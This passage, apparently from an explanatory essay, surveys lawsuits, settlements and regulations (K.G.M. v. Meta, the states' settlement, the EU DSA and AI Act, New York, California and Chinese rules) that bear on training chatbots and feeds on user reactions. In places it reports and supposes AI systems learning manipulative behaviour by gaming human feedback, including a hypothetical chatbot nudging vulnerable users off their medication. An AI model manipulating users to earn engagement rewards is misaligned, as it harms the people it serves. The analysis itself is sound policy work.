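The second reading is more convincing for lasting beliefs and votes, mainly because of the delay before they can be measured. No experiment here trained a system on opinions measured months later, and the follow-up suggests that the signal would be faint. Repeated conversations might maintain the effect, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research. If repetition does maintain it, a developer could keep rewarding immediate changes and rely on users to come back.

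The shortage of labels also depends on who is collecting them. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow the researchers to share most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects could help others train persuasive models. This restriction matters to outsiders, who would have to pay for surveys to get similar data, but it would hardly slow down a company with 800 million weekly users. If such a company asked one user in a thousand for an opinion before and after a conversation, and one in ten of them answered, it would collect 80,000 labels in a week. It could also ask the same users again a year later.

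## What limits the targets that companies may choose?

Few laws mention the targets that companies set when training AI, such as rewarding a chatbot for changing its users' opinions. Courts and legislators have mostly dealt with a narrower problem, the effect of social media on children.

### K.G.M. v. Meta

In 2023, a young Californian whom court papers call K.G.M. sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said compulsive use had contributed to her depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

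Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields American platforms from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore based the case on the platforms' design, citing endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that the court told jurors to disregard the posts and videos she had seen. Her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm.

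One internal Meta document shown to the jury contained the argument that the way to succeed with teenagers was to attract them as "tweens". Another recorded that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to come back to Instagram as to rival apps, although the minimum age was 13, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). The plaintiff's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, also produced emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that Meta used to set such goals but had since changed its approach. These documents are evidence of Meta's aims, but they can't establish how it affected any particular child.

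On 25 March 2026, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The jury was the first to find that social media apps should be treated as defective products, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

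The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Meta filed its appeal in July. Within days, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (ABC News, 2026) reported that YouTube had also appealed.

Meta's share of the damages was $4.2 million, which it takes in from advertising in about nine minutes. But the trial was a test case for thousands of similar lawsuits, and a thousand verdicts of the same size would cost the two companies $6 billion.

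### The companies' defence

Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The defence also questioned whether "social media addiction" was scientifically valid, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). YouTube said it was closer to television than to social media. By its figures, K.G.M. had watched Shorts, the part of YouTube with the endless feed she complained about, for an average of one minute a day.

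Nobody can settle the question by observing how the same child would have grown up without Instagram. In experiments, adults who left Facebook or Instagram felt only very slightly better on average, but an average for adults is weak evidence of how the apps affected one child who used them "all day long".

A more general objection is that liability for design ends up punishing speech. An endless feed hooks people only if its contents interest them, so the harm depends partly on what the feed contains, and choosing what to show people is what newspaper editors do. During the trial, the companies' lawyers repeatedly objected that questions were moving from design to content.

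The Supreme Court has given this argument some support. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. However, it declined to decide whether the same protection covers feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", which would include a feed trained purely on watch time. A company's free speech claim might therefore be weaker the more it leaves the ranking to users' reactions. Real feeds are harder to classify because they combine predicted reactions with weights and content rules that employees chose. Plaintiffs attack autoplay and notifications more readily than the ranking, partly because these features are easier to separate from content.

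### The states' case against Meta

A larger trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. State attorneys general accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. The trial ended after eight days with a settlement, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered as a binding judgment the same day. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). Meta admits no wrongdoing.

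PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) works through the agreement and puts the total payment at between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years. The main terms for users under 18 are:

- a default limit of two hours a day across Meta's apps, which leaves out messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes
- a default block from midnight to 6 am
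- pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day
- hidden counts of likes
- a regular offer to switch to a chronological feed of accounts the user follows

Only a parent can relax the time limit or the night block. Meta must also give an independent auditor data on how well the pauses work, and it is legally presumed to have complied only if it assesses the pauses and considers improving them. These requirements come close to setting Meta a target that opposes engagement.

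These terms don't specify what Meta should optimise its feeds for. Meta may still train a ranking model to increase a teenager's use from 60 minutes to 120. After that, the app shuts off short videos, so Meta can't gain from more viewing of them, but the exception for long videos gives it a reason to promote those. The chronological feed removes the target for anyone who accepts it, and adults who switched to one in the 2020 election experiments spent less time on the apps.

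Stricter limits, and the last $5 billion or so, depend on Snap, TikTok and YouTube coming under similar obligations. The Daily Journal reports that Gonzalez Rogers questioned how likely that was and worried about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits.

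### Europe's rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to limiting the target itself. The largest platforms must assess how their design, including their recommender systems, could damage people's physical and mental wellbeing, and then reduce the risk. The DSA also requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling.

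In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken these rules through infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană*. A team rewarded for engagement and retention would report an increase in either of these signs as a success.

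The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system, Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". A fine could reach 6% of annual worldwide turnover. That would be about $11 billion if turnover matched the $186 billion that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had reportedly hoped to earn in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

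On 6 November 2026, the Commission added a preliminary finding about the recommender itself, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It concerns the "rabbit hole effect", in which recommendations keep drawing people towards similar material. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision (AiSeek, *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks*, 2026).

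The European Commission has already used the DSA to end one scheme that rewarded engagement directly. TikTok Lite gave users points for watching videos and liking posts, which they could exchange for vouchers. *EE*, an article by Παπακώστα on the Greek news site Skai, reports that the Commission opened a case in April 2024 and 105 days later made TikTok's promise to withdraw the scheme from the EU legally binding. Paying users to react is much easier to identify and ban than a weight inside a ranking formula.

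The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly, in a ban that has applied since February 2025. The ban has several parts, and a system must meet all of them:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
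4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, and it also requires significant harm. The Commission's guidelines recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, without anyone intending it. A company therefore can't defend itself by saying it trained the system only to earn thumbs-ups. But the harm threshold leaves many systems outside the bans, probably including a chatbot that nudges millions of people towards a slightly worse book.

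The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to cover addictive design and unfair personalisation. Its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Act would bind companies only after the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text.

### New York, California and China

New York passed a law in 2024 against showing under-18s "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules, which she published in draft in September 2025. California passed a similar law the same year. A federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025 but blocked its requirement to hide like counts by default, on free-speech grounds. Meta has now agreed to hide them as part of the settlement.

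These laws restrict personalised feeds for minors but do not limit what the feeds are optimised for. They define an addictive feed by its use of personal data, so a social media feed that used a teenager's history to find calming videos would count as addictive just as one tuned for watch time would. Either is legal with a parent's consent.

Both states also regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person, and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break. An early draft of the California bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or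 response rates", but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.

China's rules come closest to regulating the target itself. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms forbid models that induce addiction or excessive spending. Separate rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The government's December 2025 draft of those rules prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. But a company can easily deny having such a goal. If it trains on return visits, it can say that it wants a useful product, and OpenAI says much the same about ChatGPT.

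### Would any of these rules have stopped the hearts?

Meta's reward for heart emojis is a useful test case because it was a clear example of training a chatbot on users' reactions. Suppose Meta had offered the chatbot to the public everywhere these rules apply. The answers below are inferences from the wording of each rule, not decisions by a court or regulator.

| Rule | What it regulates | Would it have forbidden the reward? |
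|---|---|---|
| US negligence law, as in K.G.M. | Harm from careless design | No, but Meta could owe damages if harm followed |
| The states' settlement with Meta | Teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook | No |
| Digital Services Act | Risks from the largest platforms | No, but Meta might have to assess and reduce the risks |
| AI Act's bans on manipulation | Manipulative or exploitative systems that cause significant harm | Almost certainly not |
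| New York and California feed laws | Personalised feeds for minors | No |
| New York and California chatbot laws | Disclosure, suicide risk, protection of minors | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Services that imitate human interaction | Probably not, unless Meta's goal was dependence |
| Digital Fairness Act | Not yet law | No |

The case meets almost none of the conditions for the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Exclamation marks and premature goodbyes are hardly manipulative techniques, leaving a heart is barely a decision, and nobody has shown that the change caused significant harm. The ban could apply to another chatbot trained with the same reward if, for example, it learned to encourage a few vulnerable users to stop taking their medication.

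The DSA might require more of Meta, because it builds its assistant into Facebook and Instagram, which count as very large platforms. Meta would then have a reason to examine the effects of a new reward before launch. But the duty is to find and reduce risks, and Meta could probably meet it by lowering the weight on hearts or adding a safety check. The law is less clear for a chatbot with its own app, since the DSA was written for services that carry or organise other people's content.

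Even the clause that California dropped might not have applied to Meta's chatbot. The clause targeted chatbots that encourage more use, but training for heart reactions made Meta's chatbot quicker to say goodbye. A regulator would have had a stronger case against Chai, which chose replies to keep people talking.

None of the rules would have required Meta to tell users that it was using their heart reactions to train the chatbot to earn more of them, except perhaps general laws on personal data. The rules left Meta to decide whether to use this reward and how much weight to give it. OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour was also its own policy, which it can change without asking a regulator.
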